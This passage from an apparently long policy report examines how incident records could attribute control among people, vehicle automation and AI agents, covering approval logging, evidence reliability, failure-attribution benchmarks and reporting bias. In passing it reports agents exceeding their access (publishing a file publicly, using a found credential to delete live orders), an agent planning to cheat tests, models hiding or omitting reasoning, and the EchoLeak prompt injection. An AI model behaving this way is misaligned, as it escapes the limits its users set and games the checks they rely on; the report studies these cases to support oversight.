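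The capacity being considered for the regulation was 2,500 timestamps, to cover about six months of use. That is roughly 14 a day, and the number can be this small because the recorder logs only changes of control and a few other events. A log of an agent's handoffs could be similarly short, even if the agent took thousands of actions. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules extend the requirement for such a recorder to automated driving systems more generally. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends also recording when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, and adding continuous data on its movement and sensors around the time of a collision.

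### Three rules for the same crash

A report can turn such a log into a control attribution in three main ways. The impact rule names whoever was in control at the moment of harm. The window rule names everyone who was in control during the last *w* seconds before the harm; NHTSA sets *w* to 30. The timeline rule uses the whole control timeline, split into intervals wherever the controller or the autonomy setting changes.

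Suppose a Level 2 system has been on for 12 minutes at 67 mph when a stopped fire engine comes into view, 8 seconds ahead. The system disengages 0.8 seconds before impact, and the driver never brakes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Impact | Driver |
| Window, *w* = 0.5 seconds | Driver |
| Window, *w* = 5 seconds | System and driver |
| Window, *w* = 30 seconds | System and driver |
| Timeline | System for 727.2 seconds, then driver for 0.8 seconds |

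The impact rule is the same as a window of zero seconds. The 30-second window is better because it includes the system, but it would also include the system if the driver had switched it off 25 seconds before impact and then run a red light. A 5-second window would separate these two crashes, but it would leave out the system if an inattentive driver had received control 10 seconds before impact and was still working out what was happening. An analyst can apply either of the simpler rules to a timeline, but can't rebuild the timeline from the results.

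A timeline needs three marks to show which intervals mattered: when the controller issued the harmful action, when someone could last have stopped it, and when the harm occurred. For each mark, the record should name the controller and anyone else who could have stepped in.

In the fire engine crash, hard braking at 7.5 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 60 metres. To avoid the collision, someone had to start braking at least 2.0 seconds before impact. At that point the system was the controller and the driver could have overridden it. The harmful action was a failure to brake, which has no timestamp, so the first two marks belong at 2.0 seconds before impact. By the time the driver became the controller, the fire engine was 24 metres away, and hard braking from there would have reduced the impact speed only to 52 mph.

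These calculations depend on assumptions about the road, the brakes and the driver. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice the danger 3.5 seconds before impact. The record should therefore state how the reporter worked out the last stopping point, and allow that point to be given as a range.

### A plan approved ten hours earlier

The choice of rule matters much more with agents. Suppose a manager at another online shop approves an agent's plan to delete customer accounts unused for two years. The agent schedules the job for the night. The job treats missing login dates as very old ones and deletes 4,000 active accounts along with the unused ones.

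| Time | Event | Controller | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:05 | The manager approves the plan | Manager, then agent | |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The agent deletes the accounts | Agent | Harmful action issued |
| Tuesday 02:01 | The agent's session ends | None | |
| Tuesday 02:30 | The period for restoring deleted accounts ends | None | Last point at which it could be stopped |
| Tuesday 08:10 | A customer can't log in to collect an order | None | Harm |

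The impact rule identifies no controller, because nothing was acting at 08:10, and a 30-second window doesn't identify one either. The window would have to be more than six hours long to include the agent, and more than 16 hours long to include the manager's approval. If ten agent sessions an hour used the customer system, a 16-hour window would include about 160 sessions, nearly all irrelevant. If the manager had approved the plan on a Friday to run early on Monday, the approval would have come 64 hours before the harm, and a 16-hour window would have missed it.

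Measuring the 30 seconds back from the deletion at 02:00 would identify the agent but omit the approval, so a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had agreed to the deletion.

A fixed time window works fairly well for cars because a driver's actions usually affect the car's path for only a few seconds. But an AI agent's plan, permission or stored instruction can stay in effect until somebody removes it, so how long ago a handoff happened is weak evidence of whether it mattered.

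Under Regulation 157, an investigator can normally retrieve the handoffs from the last 30 seconds before the car's crash recorder triggered. If there were none, the investigator must still be able to retrieve the most recent activation or deactivation since the car was last powered on. This exception suggests a better approach for agents, in which the record goes back from each mark to the most recent handoff, however old, and from there to the instruction that started the task.

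Choosing where to start the timeline requires judgement, and a reporter could pick whichever instruction makes someone else look responsible. A fixed 30-second rule would prevent this. A sensible compromise is to use a simple test, such as whether an agent issued the harmful action, to decide whether a company must report, and a timeline to describe what happened. The form could ask reporters why they started the timeline where they did.

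The marks also help identify remedies. In this case, the last chance to reverse the deletion came 30 minutes after it, but nobody was at work. The shop might gain more from keeping deleted accounts for a week than from asking the manager to read plans more carefully.

### Handoffs involving agents

A car has a wheel, pedals and a switch, while an agent can gain or lose control in more ways. Six kinds of handoff cover most cases:

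| Handoff | What happens | What the record should add |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A person gives the agent a task | The exact instruction and any limits |
| Approval | The agent asks to proceed and a person decides | What the person saw and answered |
| Interruption | A person tries to stop or redirect the agent | Whether and when the agent stopped |
| Escalation | The agent or its software refers a decision to a person | Why, and whether anyone received it |
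| Timeout | Nobody answers within a set time | Whether the agent stopped or continued |
| Transfer | One agent passes work to another | The instructions, context and permissions it passed on |

An agent's escalation to a person resembles a car's takeover request, and a timeout resembles the driver's failure to respond. Regulation 157 specifies what the car must do in that case, but an agent's software may treat silence as a refusal, as permission or as a reason to try something else. A record that said only "no response" would omit which of these someone chose when configuring the software.

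The cause of an escalation also matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewing software blocked this and asked the user what to do next. An entry that said "The agent asked for help" would be misleading, because the reviewing software stopped the upload.

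Every handoff also needs a result: completed, refused, abandoned or unknown. The record should give separate times for the offer or request and for when the new party actually had control. A form that accepted only completed handoffs would omit the shop engineer's failed attempt at 10:33, which is probably the best evidence that the stop button was defective.

### Whether approval transfers control

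Approvals are the hardest handoffs to interpret. When an agent asks to run a command and the user agrees, the agent has chosen the action and the user has allowed it. The user may have exercised real control or approved by reflex. If it was a reflex, naming the user as controller would put them in a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for something they had little control over.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether users are careful, because most of the commands are probably safe. The company also described a more direct test, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could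 run.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Neither the reviewer nor the testers caught 110 of them.

Such an approval reveals little. As a rough calculation, suppose people approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. Knowing that somebody approved a command then reduces the odds that it was dangerous by about 11%, or by about 2% after 50 prompts. These results are only approximate because the percentages come from different groups of people, but an approval late in a long session is clearly weak evidence that anyone checked the command.

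The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so real users might be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to support making automated review the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own modes and tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

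People seem to think more before approving a plan than before approving a single action. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous, but the rejections still suggest that they read it. The manager's approval at 16:05 therefore probably deserves more weight than a fortieth click on "yes". However, the manager agreed to delete accounts unused for two years. Unless the plan mentioned missing dates, the agent decided how to handle them.

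Users approve many actions long before the software takes them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Overall, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. In an incident report, "approved by the user" might therefore refer to a decision made weeks earlier about a different command. Such a rule is a standing delegation, and the timeline should record when the user created it.

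The same problem appeared in the Autopilot crashes. The system checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, and most of them did, even in the last second before impact. A hand on the wheel and a click on "approve" are both easy to log, but neither shows that the person was paying attention.

An incident record should show an approval as a transfer of one decision, whether to proceed, and list the agent as controlling everything it chose itself. It should describe the transfer as effective only if the person could see what the action would do, had time to consider it and could stop it by refusing. If evidence of these conditions is missing, "approved, quality unknown" would be more accurate than "human in control".

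### What to log about an approval

Software can collect most of the necessary evidence when it displays the prompt:

| Item | What to log | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | The exact text on the screen, including anything cut off or hidden | The person can't have assessed a target that the prompt didn't show |
| Source of the decision | A fresh answer, an earlier rule or an automated reviewer | Separates a person's choice from a standing permission |
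| Time taken | When the prompt appeared and when the answer came | Can rule out careful reading |
| Earlier prompts | The number already answered in the session | Attention seems to fall as this rises |
| Ability to refuse | The options offered, and what the agent did after a refusal | A refusal has little value if the agent tries another route |
| Ability to reverse | Whether anyone could undo the action, how, and until when | Places the last stopping point on the timeline |

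The overnight deletion shows why the exact text is useful. If the plan showed only "delete 31,000 inactive accounts", the manager had no way to notice the missing dates. If it included a line like "accounts with no login date: 4,000, treated as inactive", the manager had a fair chance to object. A log with only "plan approved, 16:05" would be the same in both cases.

Response times are easy to misuse. Somebody who approves a 200-word command in one second can't have read it, since most people read about four words a second. But a two-minute delay doesn't prove careful reading, because the person may have been away from the screen. A short delay may also be reasonable if the command is familiar. Investigators should compare the response time with the length and novelty of what the person saw, and should not convert it into a score.

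A company that relies on approvals could also test them before anything goes wrong. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether staff notice them, and Anthropic's experiment used much the same method. The company could occasionally show a team a harmless but alarming prompt and record how many people refused it. An incident report could then include the team's refusal rate, which would be better evidence about its approvals than the testers' 13.6%.

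## The evidence behind each entry

An entry in a control timeline looks the same whether it comes from a log or somebody's memory. "The agent starts deleting live orders" could be based on a database record, a customer's guess or the agent's later explanation. Crash regulators faced this problem early because they wanted reports before anyone had checked them.

### Reporting an allegation

Under NHTSA's order, an allegation is enough to require a company to report, as in the hypothetical van crash. The law firms Hogan Lovells (2021) and Buchalter (2023) describe the same rule in earlier versions of the order, and Buchalter adds that incomplete information is also enough.

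The rule stops a company from delaying a report by putting off its own investigation. It also means that some reports will be wrong, so readers have to judge a report's reliability from the form's fields for engagement status, source and available data. The field for the type of system engaged also accepts "Unknown, see Narrative". Under the instructions for an earlier version of the form, hosted on omb.report, companies had to choose the highest-level system active at any time in the 30-second window.

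In the van crash, the manufacturer at first has only the driver's complaint, so the system's engagement is an allegation. The manufacturer can later treat the engagement as verified based on the car's data, although the same data contradicts part of the driver's story. As with Tesla's remote operators, "verified" doesn't mean that the system was steering at impact.

NHTSA publishes charts by type of system but no count of how often companies had verified that the system was engaged. The closest substitute is its Autopilot review, in which investigators rejected the allegation of full engagement in about 10% of the crashes they could classify. This figure covers one manufacturer and may not be typical, but it is too high for alleged engagement to be counted as verified.

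A database of agent incidents could follow the same rule by reporting allegations promptly, labelling them as allegations, and updating them. The labels need careful handling in comparisons between companies. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. A ranking that counted only verified agent incidents would similarly penalise the companies that kept the best logs.

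### Four kinds of missing answer

"Unknown, see Narrative" refers the reader to the free text, which the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. If the narrative is withheld, the reader learns nothing from either field. NHTSA also describes the reports in its "Other" file as ones in which the type of system "was not reported". That could mean the company skipped the question, or that it looked and couldn't tell.

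Federal data on fatal crashes is more precise about missing information. R Project's *Searchable Codebooks* lists three codes for missing air bag information: one for people who were not in a motor vehicle, one for "not reported", and one for cases where somebody reported that deployment was unknown. The field for alcohol tests likewise separates a test that nobody gave from one that the person refused, and an investigator would draw very different conclusions from the two.

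An agent schema needs at least four codes. The examples below answer the question "Did the agent stop when told to?"

| Code | Meaning | Example | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Somebody looked and couldn't tell | Two logs conflict | Look for other evidence |
| Not recorded | No system captured the fact | The software doesn't log stop commands | Press for better logging |
| Withheld | The reporter has the answer but hasn't published it | The company treats the log as confidential | Ask a regulator with access |
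| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise | Nobody tried to stop the agent | Leave the case out of the rate |

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents. Attempts to stop the agent succeeded in 30 and failed in 20, and the other 50 reports have no answer. If those 50 are left blank, the failure rate among attempts could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. If instead 25 are coded as not applicable, 10 as not recorded, 10 as withheld and 5 as unknown, there were 75 attempts, and the failure rate is between 27% and 60%. If a regulator then reads the 10 withheld logs and finds 5 failures, the range narrows to between 33% and 53%. The codes show which gaps somebody could close, although they add no new evidence about any single incident.

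Entries that have an answer also need a label. In the report template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, reporters mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, but they describe the system's autonomy in free text, with no such boxes. Extending these labels to every entry about control and adding the source would be sensible, so that a reader could tell "engineer approved the plan, from the software's log" from "engineer approved the plan, according to the vendor".

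### What investigators need from an agent

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that investigators of agent incidents need. They designed the list to help find causes, but most of it also helps show who or what was in control.

| Information | Examples | Control questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, written reasoning, actions, timestamps, records from each part of the scaffolding | Which agent acted, when, on whose instructions, and whether it had read planted text |
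| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, change logs, configuration, access for rerunning the system | What the agent was built and configured to do, and what had changed recently |
| Tool information | Each tool's version and functions, the credentials used, its state before and after | What the agent could reach, on whose authority, and what it altered |

For the shop whose coding agent deleted live orders, the activity log would show the agent acting at 10:14, but the tool information would show how it got into the live database. The list includes how an agent gained access to a tool, whether with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created. The shop's agent used a credential it had found, so the list would need another option. The list also has no separate item for approvals, so an investigator would have to look for them in the scaffolding's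 logs, if the scaffolding kept any.

Ezell and colleagues say the report should contain the exact version, basic facts about the tools, and the non-sensitive parts of the logs. They say the company should keep the complete logs, change logs and details of each tool interaction, and give them to investigators on request. Only the user can provide some facts, such as which accounts and permissions the user had granted.

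Their example of what happens without this material is EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public advisories show that an outsider could redirect the system, but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A record could therefore classify the case as a hijacking but couldn't explain why it worked.

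### How far to trust each source

Logs that software writes automatically are usually the best evidence of who was acting, but their reliability depends on their design. In the shop's case, the database's log would show the colleague's name, and the agent's log might show "staging". The best check is to compare logs from different systems. If the agent's software and the database both logged a deletion at 10:15, an error in one log is unlikely to explain it. If only one did, the record should note the disagreement.

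The agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is less reliable but more tempting, because it can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. But Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave. An investigator who finds no bad plan in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that there was none, especially if the developer rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning during training.

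A model's written reasoning can also leave things out without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Those models are old, and a long task may force a model to write down more of its working than a quiz question does. Still, Anthropic relied on what its models wrote when it first explained their attacks on real companies, and it backed away from that explanation in 2026, which also suggests that written reasoning can be incomplete.

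An agent's written reasoning is therefore good evidence of what it wrote before it acted, but weaker evidence of why it acted. Knowing what it wrote is often enough for a control timeline. If the shop's agent wrote "the staging login fails, so I will try the other credential" at 10:14, that sentence helps establish when it made the decision, even if it doesn't show everything that led the model to act.

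An account that the agent gives afterwards is weaker evidence still. When a user asks "why did you delete the orders?", the model generates new text from whatever is left in its context. If the software has since condensed the session, the relevant steps may be gone, and the model may fill the gap with something plausible. The question can also suggest an answer. Such an account can help an investigator decide where to look, but it should not be the only evidence for an entry.

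Users know things that no log contains, such as what they meant by an instruction and whether they were looking at the screen. They also forget, and they may have a reason to blame the agent, just as the vendor may have a reason to blame the user. The Autopilot review gives reason to be cautious about claims that the machine was in charge. But a system that relied on logs alone would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI, where people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

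Press reports usually repeat information from one of these other sources. Three articles that quote the same social media post amount to one piece of testimony, so a database should record the original source as well as the article. Journalists sometimes obtain logs or get a company to confirm a detail, and an entry based on such evidence deserves more weight than one based on the headline.

### Searching the logs for the decisive step

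Even a complete log can be too long for anyone to read. Researchers have been trying to automate part of the work through "failure attribution", in which software is given the log of a failed task and must identify the responsible agent and the step where things went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first test set, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The task is to find the "decisive error" in each failure. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that one action corrected. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

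*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the set. One agent retrieved tables of film rankings at step 12. A second agent made the decisive error at step 16, when it compared two rankings and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19 the system answered that the lists shared five films, when the correct number was six.

People find it hard to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The first automated methods identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the right step in at most 14.2%. By October 2026, DeFA had reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step, and the step it chose was within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of cases.

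Some methods also receive the correct answer to the original task, which makes the error easier to find. Without that answer, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) found the right step in 32.8% of the runs from a hand-built system and 50.0% of those from automatically generated ones, or about 45% overall. They got their best results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so better methods seem to account for a good part of the progress.

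Results on other test sets vary widely. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tests its method on LongRCA, whose runs average 156 steps. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one method on both natural and artificial failures. The artificial ones came from Who&When Pro, whose makers, according to *ReCast* (2026), inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed.

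| Test set | Failures | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best of the first methods, Zhang and colleagues | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| LongRCA | Long runs | Luo and colleagues | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | One inserted error | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

The last figure is the least relevant to real incidents. The artificial runs average about 6 records each, compared with about 27 steps in TraceElephant, so even a guess would be right more often on them. An inserted error may also stand out from the surrounding text in a way a natural one does not.

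TraceElephant also shows how much attribution depends on what the log records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) created it because the logs in Who&When contain what the agents produced but not what they received. They judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. With full records, their standard method found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and details of the system's setup, those figures were 54% and 17%. Letting the software rerun parts of the task raised the figure for steps to 33%. An incident form that collects only an agent's actions would therefore miss much of the evidence for its mistakes.

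The two test sets define the error to be found differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because its error was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker, because the failure was still avoidable until the check. Both answers are reasonable, and choosing between them involves a view about what each agent should have done.

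For that reason, the output of such software belongs with the analysis of causes, not in the controller field. The controller at step 16 is whichever agent the log shows acting at that step, so identifying it doesn't require a prediction. The software is more useful for deciding which part of a long log to read first. It could also help in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents. However, the Who&When definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, and those agents were working at the same time.

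### Keeping logs long enough and intact

A log can serve as evidence only if it still exists when someone investigates. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies set a default storage period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set a longer period from the start for riskier work, such as helping users with financial decisions or shopping through their accounts.

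The EU's AI Act sets duties by type of system. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act specifies little about what most of these logs must contain, but it is more specific about remote biometric identification. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Listing the people who verified the result comes close to recording human control, but the requirement applies only to this narrow use. A coding agent at an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

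Voluntary guidance from Sidhu and colleagues goes further, asking companies to keep a timestamped record of changes to the model, its safeguards, its access to tools and the approvals for deploying it. In the shop's case, such a record might have shown when the colleague created the second credential and who agreed to leave it in the configuration file. They also want logs to be "tamper-evident", so that any alteration leaves a trace.

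A common way to do this is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry is stored with a hash *h*, computed from the entry *e* and the hash before it:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

If someone changes the entry for 10:14, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The company could still rewrite the whole chain, so someone outside the company needs to hold a recent hash for comparison. The log should also be stored where the agent can't write to it. The shop's agent had command-line access, and an agent that deletes files to free up space could delete its own history without meaning to hide it.

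A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. It can't show that the software recorded everything or that the entries were true, so an entry with a false "staging" label would still pass the check.

Logs from different products also need a common format before anyone can combine them. One candidate is PROV, a general standard for recording where data came from, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV can link an activity to an agent and show that one agent acted on behalf of another, so it could record that the coding agent deleted the orders on the engineer's behalf. However, it defines an agent as something that bears some form of responsibility for an activity. A database that used PROV would therefore need a note explaining that its entries show who was acting and imply nothing about fault.

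### The privacy objection

An agent's log can contain a user's medical questions, a company's source code and the contents of other people's emails. Many of those people never agreed to have this information stored, and a collection of such logs would be an attractive target for thieves. Removing names may not be enough to protect them, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. They acknowledge that their own guidelines are in tension, because full traceability requires detailed logs while protecting privacy means collecting as little as possible.

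Under tiered access, the public sees a redacted report and only authorised investigators see the full log. This reduces much of the worry about publication, but somebody still has to guard the sensitive data. Restricting access also makes the findings harder to check. Ezell and colleagues note that the few people with access, such as regulators, may lack the technical expertise to analyse an incident in depth. They suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends, so that private investigations still lead to some public accountability.

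Another reply is to keep logs briefly and preserve them only when somebody reports an incident. That protects the great majority of users, whose sessions never harm anyone. It works well for the shop, where an alert arrived within minutes, but badly for an attack that stays hidden for months. If the vendor never stores a customer's data, there may be nothing to preserve, and the correct entry in many fields would be "not recorded". Ezell and colleagues would limit such zero-storage arrangements to customers who meet strict criteria.

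A control timeline raises fewer privacy concerns than a full log, because most of it can be recorded without keeping what anyone wrote. The times, the agent's identifier, the permission mode, the source of each approval and the system the agent reached would fill a few lines per session, much as a car's recorder stores changes of control rather than video of the journey. A company could keep those lines for years and delete the prompts after a month. The lines can still reveal when a person was working and on what, so they need protection too.

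The short record would settle who was acting and under which setting, but not every dispute about control. Checking a claim that an outsider hijacked the agent, or that an approval was uninformed, requires text that the company may have deleted by the time the dispute arises.

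## Missing, duplicate, late and redacted reports

Comparing products takes hundreds of reports, and the comparison can be wrong even if every entry is accurate. One company may find most of its incidents and another only a few. A crash may be reported several times, months late, or without its most useful details. NHTSA's crash data has all of these problems.

### Companies that hear about more crashes

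A company's duty to report starts when it learns of a crash, so a company that learns of fewer crashes can lawfully report fewer. Tesla had filed 2,308 of the more than 2,600 Level 2 reports by August 2025, according to IMPO's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes*. IMPO attributes this to Tesla making most of the partly automated cars in the United States. The crash data that Tesla's cars send to the company probably also raised its share.

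NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) examines two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed the data collection system to transmit crash data. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

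The number of reports a company can be expected to file is

*R* = *m* × *c* × *p*

where *m* is the number of miles driven with the system on, *c* is the number of reportable crashes per mile, and *p* is the share of those crashes that the company learns about. NHTSA's public file contains only *R*. Suppose two systems cover the same distance:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 100 million | 100 million |
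| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |
| Crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Share the company learns about | 90% | 30% |
| Reports | 90 | 60 |

System B crashes twice as often as System A, but its maker files a third fewer reports. Dividing by mileage doesn't correct this, because A still has 0.9 reports per million miles and B has 0.6. With equal mileage, the safer system will have more reports whenever its maker's advantage in detecting crashes is larger than the system's advantage in avoiding them. Here, A crashes half as often as B, but A's maker detects three times as large a share of crashes.

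The same bias can distort the control fields. NHTSA warns that a crash may be missing from the data if the owner of a poorly connected car never mentioned that the automation was on. A driver who braked two seconds before impact may well think of the crash as an ordinary one. Suppose that in 40% of each system's crashes, the driver took over in the last few seconds. System A's maker would report about 36 late handoffs among its 90 crashes. If System B's maker heard about only 8 of its 80 late handoffs, those 8 would make up 13% of its 60 reports, against 40% for A. System A would appear more prone to late handoffs, although they were equally common in both systems.

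Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer that can technically receive data from its cars to find and report those cars' crashes. In May 2026 NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice. It also checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. Consumer Reports' proposal would stop companies from benefiting by not looking at their own data. But it might also tempt them to build cars that send less data, so it would probably need a minimum recording requirement. The NTSB listed the lack of such a requirement among the problems in the Ford crashes.

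Reports from a connected fleet can also be incomplete. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system made by Tesla. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have caused under-reporting for part of the period it studied.

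AI agents differ even more in how visible they are to their developers. Anthropic found its models' attacks on real companies by searching its own transcripts. A developer that releases a model for customers to run on their own computers has no transcripts to search, so it could have more incidents and report none. An incident form should therefore record how the company found the incident, and a company's annual filing should give the share of its agents' sessions it can examine. Researchers could then limit some comparisons to incidents that outsiders noticed, because finding those depends less on the company's own monitoring.

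### One crash in several rows

A single crash can appear in several rows of NHTSA's files. When a company updates a report, the report keeps its identifier but gets a new version number. NHTSA listed three versions of one report when it opened an investigation into the automated driving company Avride. Anyone who counts rows will count that crash three times. Counting only the latest version solves this, but the older versions are worth saving because they show how a company's account of who was in control changed.

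Reports from different companies are harder to combine. NHTSA adds a "Same Incident ID" to link reports about the same crash. If the vehicle identification number or another value is missing or wrong, the ID may fail to link those reports or may link the wrong ones, and it can differ between versions of one report.

Such errors affect some companies more than others. Suppose one robotaxi company builds, programs and operates its own cars, while three companies share these jobs in a rival service. Each service has 100 crashes. Before June 2025, the three companies could have filed 300 reports, one each per crash. If an analyst failed to match any of the reports for 10 of those crashes, they would count them as 30 and get a total of 120. The rival service would then appear to have 20% more crashes because three companies shared the work.

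Letting one company report a crash for all the companies involved, as NHTSA now does, reduces duplicates but can remove a second account of the crash. If the developer believes its software was driving and the operator believes a remote employee was, an investigator needs to see both reports. The exception for materially different information helps only if a company recognises that its information is different.

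Agent incidents are likely to produce more duplicate reports than vehicle crashes do. The model developer, the maker of the agent software, the deployer and the victim could all report the same deletion, and agents have no number plate to connect the reports. A database could match reports by agent instance and the time of the harmful action. It should then link them to one incident but keep each party's account separate, because a disagreement about who was in control is also evidence.

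### Counts without mileage

The order doesn't collect mileage, but researchers can sometimes get it from robotaxi companies. Waymo publishes the distance its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and researchers, including some who work for Waymo, divide its reported crashes by that distance. They compare the resulting crash rate with a human one based on police records and estimates of road traffic.

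Suppose a company's driverless cars travel 100 million miles and have 50 crashes in which an air bag opens, or 0.5 per million miles. If human drivers in the same cities have 1.5 such crashes per million miles, the driverless rate is a third of the human one. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The company's mileage is correct | The figure comes from the company, and the crash file has nothing to check it against |
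| Crashes and miles cover the same driving | The crashes include cars with test drivers, but the miles do not |
| The driving conditions are similar | The human figure includes motorways or weather that the robotaxis avoid |
| Both sources find the same share of crashes | Police never hear about many minor collisions |
| Both rates count the same thing | One counts crashes, while the other counts vehicles in crashes |

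Under-reporting by the public can substantially change how robotaxis compare with human drivers. NHTSA has estimated that people don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage to police. If police records give an injury crash rate of 2.0 per million miles for human drivers, the corrected rate is 2.0 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.9. The correction makes robotaxis look better, so readers should see the result both with and without it. Comparing only crashes in which an air bag opened avoids part of this problem, because it is clear whether an air bag opened and people are less likely to leave such crashes unreported.

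Researchers need the control fields to match crashes to miles. To count only driverless crashes, they have to use the driver or operator field. Tesla's report on the barricade crash has "None" in that field even though there was a remote driver, so the crash would be counted as driverless.

Crash rates are even harder to calculate for Level 2 systems, because the right denominator is the distance driven with the system on, which usually only the manufacturer can know. Drivers tend to use these systems on motorways, where everyone has fewer crashes per mile, so a comparison with all human driving would make the systems look safer than they are.

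For agents, researchers first have to decide what to count instead of miles. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Sessions | 1 million | 1 million |
| Actions | 50 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents per million actions | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Agent X looks twice as dangerous per session but less than half as dangerous per action, because people give it longer jobs. Both figures are correct, but a customer choosing an agent for one job might prefer incidents per session, while an engineer looking for unsafe actions might prefer incidents per action. Companies should report total sessions and total actions separately for each permission mode. If they consider exact totals commercially sensitive, reporting ranges would still be much better than reporting nothing.

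### What companies may withhold

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three of the public fields. All three bear on control:

| Field | What readers lose if a company withholds it |
|---|---|
| Automation feature version | Whether the same feature was in control in several crashes |
| Within operational design domain | Whether the system was driving somewhere its designers never meant it to drive |
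| Narrative | The order in which people and systems gained, lost or tried to take control |

Once a company properly requests confidentiality, NHTSA keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. It cannot share the information even with state governments. The public files also give only the month and year of each crash, which makes it harder to find the matching police report.

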